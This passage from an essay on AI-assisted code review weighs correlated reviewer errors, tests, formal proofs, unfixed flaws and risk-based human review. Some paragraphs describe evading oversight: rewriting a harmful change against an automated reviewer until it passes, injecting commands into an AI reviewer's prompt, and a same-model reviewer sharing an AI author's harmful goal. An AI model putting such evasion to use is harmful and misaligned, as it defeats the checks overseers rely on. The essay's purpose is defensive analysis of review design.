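where *m* is the share each reviewer misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, 19.5% of defects get past both. The second reviewer catches 70% of all defects when working alone, but only 35% of those that the first one missed.

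A company that knows only the 70% will therefore expect too much of a second check. The same problem arises between a reviewer and the author. Suppose an agent misreads a vague request for gift cards and decides that refunds should go back to the customer's bank card. Another copy of the same model will probably misread the request the same way and find the code correct. The agent has probably also fixed the mistakes it can recognize, so those left for its copy to find are disproportionately ones the model can't recognize.

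Studies of AI models suggest that having a different company's model review the code helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two wrong answers chosen at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

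*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that a model judging others' answers tends to favour models similar to itself. Neither study measured code review, so they don't give a value of *r* for the formula, but they are a good reason not to assume it is zero.

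People share blind spots too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. A human and an AI may well make less similar mistakes than two humans or two AIs, so Prince's word "uncorrelated" is more plausible if he meant that Cloudflare's AI reviewers make different mistakes from its engineers. But 97% of the research and development staff use AI coding tools, so much of the code probably comes from models similar to those that review it.

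A company can measure the overlap between human and automated review by planting faults in code and recording which ones each reviewer catches. It should then judge an automated reviewer by the share it catches of the faults that people missed. By that measure, the best tool might be one with a mediocre overall score that is unusually good at catching the timing errors people miss.

Sabotage makes the problem worse, because a saboteur can test a harmful change against the automated review before submitting it. Cloudflare's engineers can run the same review on their own laptops, which is useful for fixing honest mistakes early. But a saboteur could use it to rewrite a harmful change until the agents found nothing, and the tool's average catch rate would then be a poor guide to whether it would catch the submitted version. Testing versions on a colleague is much riskier, since each attempt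 might arouse suspicion.

An author can also try to slip commands into the AI reviewer's prompt. Cloudflare removes certain markers from the descriptions of changes to guard against this. If the author is an AI agent that has a harmful goal, a reviewer running the same model might have the same goal. These are reasons to have some changes reviewed by people, or by a system whose workings the author can't inspect.

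### What tests, gradual release and proofs leave out

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) examines how much automated tests miss. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source projects judge 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed the tests. They could reject a change because it didn't work, broke other code, or was badly written.

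METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR used that figure instead of 100% as the baseline for the AI's results. Human review is noisy as well as slow, and the noise makes it an imperfect standard for automated checks.

StrongDM's hidden scenarios make it harder for an agent to cheat, but like tests they cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

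Gradual release can expose faults that nobody anticipated, but it easily misses rare ones. A higher volume of changes also makes rollback harder. A company that merges 3,000 changes a month releases about 100 a day, so when an alarm goes off, engineers first have to work out which change to withdraw.

Formal verification offers much stronger assurance. A person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that the code has some property, and a program checks each step. This used to take so much work that few companies considered it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with a partner called Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

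A program that checks proofs accepts correct ones and rejects faulty ones, whether a person, an honest agent or a saboteur wrote them, so the author's blind spots hardly affect the result. For the properties it covers, a proof is therefore better than any amount of reading the code.

But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. Suppose the online shop specifies that a gift card's balance must never fall below zero. Code that lets a customer spend a $50 card twice can satisfy this specification, because each purchase sets the balance to zero. The shop should have specified that the purchases charged to a card must never total more than the money paid into it. Somebody has to think of that requirement, and if the agent that wrote the code also writes the specification, it may make the same mistake in both.

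Proofs also come with conditions. Anthropic reported a proof that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, for inputs up to a set size. The proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, so it can't rule out timing faults like the gift-card one. Memory errors are well suited to proof because nearly everyone agrees that a program should have none. Refund rules are harder to check by proof because they differ between shops and may be known only to an engineer who has just been laid off.

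Proofs could still save reviewers a lot of time. A specification can be much shorter than the code it describes, so a company with few reviewers might have them read specifications and let software check that the code meets them. This would suit payment rules and access permissions better than, say, the layout of a web page.

### Flaws found but not fixed

Finding more faults helps users only if someone then fixes them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations a model with unusual hacking ability so that they could secure their software. The security firm VulnCheck later published a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The firm counted 217 flaws listed as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers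 Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of the total were listed as fixed.

The same count is also some of the best evidence for automated checking. These flaws were in software that people had written and released, and human review had not removed them. Some of the delay may be temporary, since maintainers need time to respond and some of their repairs may not be in the ledger yet. But a maintainer has to confirm that each flaw is real, find a repair that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Many maintainers are volunteers with little time, as the maintainer of xz was.

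AI can write many of the repairs, but those repairs need review. If a maintainer took two hours to check and fix each of the 4,866 reports with AI's help, the total would be almost 10,000 hours. That would use all the reading time of the imaginary company's 80 remaining reviewers for six months.

The backlog is less of a problem for new code inside a company. When an automated reviewer finds a fault in a pull request, the author is available, nobody depends on the code yet, and an agent can usually revise it in minutes. A company that runs the same tool on its old code may end up with a backlog like the maintainers'. If it has laid off the people who understood that code, it will also have a written record of known flaws it hasn't fixed.

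### Which changes a person should read

Debian and OWASP require a person to review every change, so they don't have to decide how far to trust automated review. According to Newman and colleagues, they cite security and the need for human responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) also raises responsibility, objecting that StrongDM's approach inverts how we assign it for what software does and that existing regulation isn't ready for that. StrongDM builds security products, so its customers have more reason than most to care who is responsible for the code.

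Requiring human review of every change is a simple rule, and it leaves no category of changes in which a saboteur can be sure of avoiding human review. But it doesn't give reviewers more time to read. At the imaginary company, the 80 reviewers would have 32 minutes for each of the 3,000 changes, and many would probably meet the rule by approving changes without comment. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, silent approvals became more common as automated review came to cover more changes than human review did.

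Such a rule also has to define who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for changes written by people. This suggests that open-source projects became more careful. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, and that developer may really be the author.

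The main alternative is review by risk, in which people read only the changes that could do the most harm and automated checks handle the rest. Amazon's temporary two-reviewer rule for its most important systems was a version of this. Suppose the imaginary company's reviewers read only the riskiest fifth of its changes. They would have 160 minutes for each, so they could probably return to catching 60% of the defects in what they read. At present they catch 28% of all defects. Review by risk would catch more of the severe defects if at least 47% (0.28 ÷ 0.60) of them were in that fifth.

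However, more minor defects would escape. If defects overall were spread evenly, people would catch only 18 a month instead of 42, and the company would depend on automated review to catch the rest. The trade-off seems worthwhile for a company where the worst defects could expose customers' card numbers. To deter sabotage, its reviewers could also read a random tenth of the other changes and still have almost two hours for each change they read.

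Identifying the riskiest fifth of changes is hard. Cloudflare automatically sorts changes to decide how many AI agents should examine each one. In the simplified version of the rule it published, a change of ten lines or fewer gets only two agents, unless it touches a file whose name or location suggests security. The one-line change that would have broken authentication at Anthropic might have gotten only two agents, because its danger came from what depended on that line. An engineer who knew the service could have recognized the danger immediately. A company that plans to base review on risk should have its engineers mark the dangerous parts of the code before it decides which engineers to lay off.
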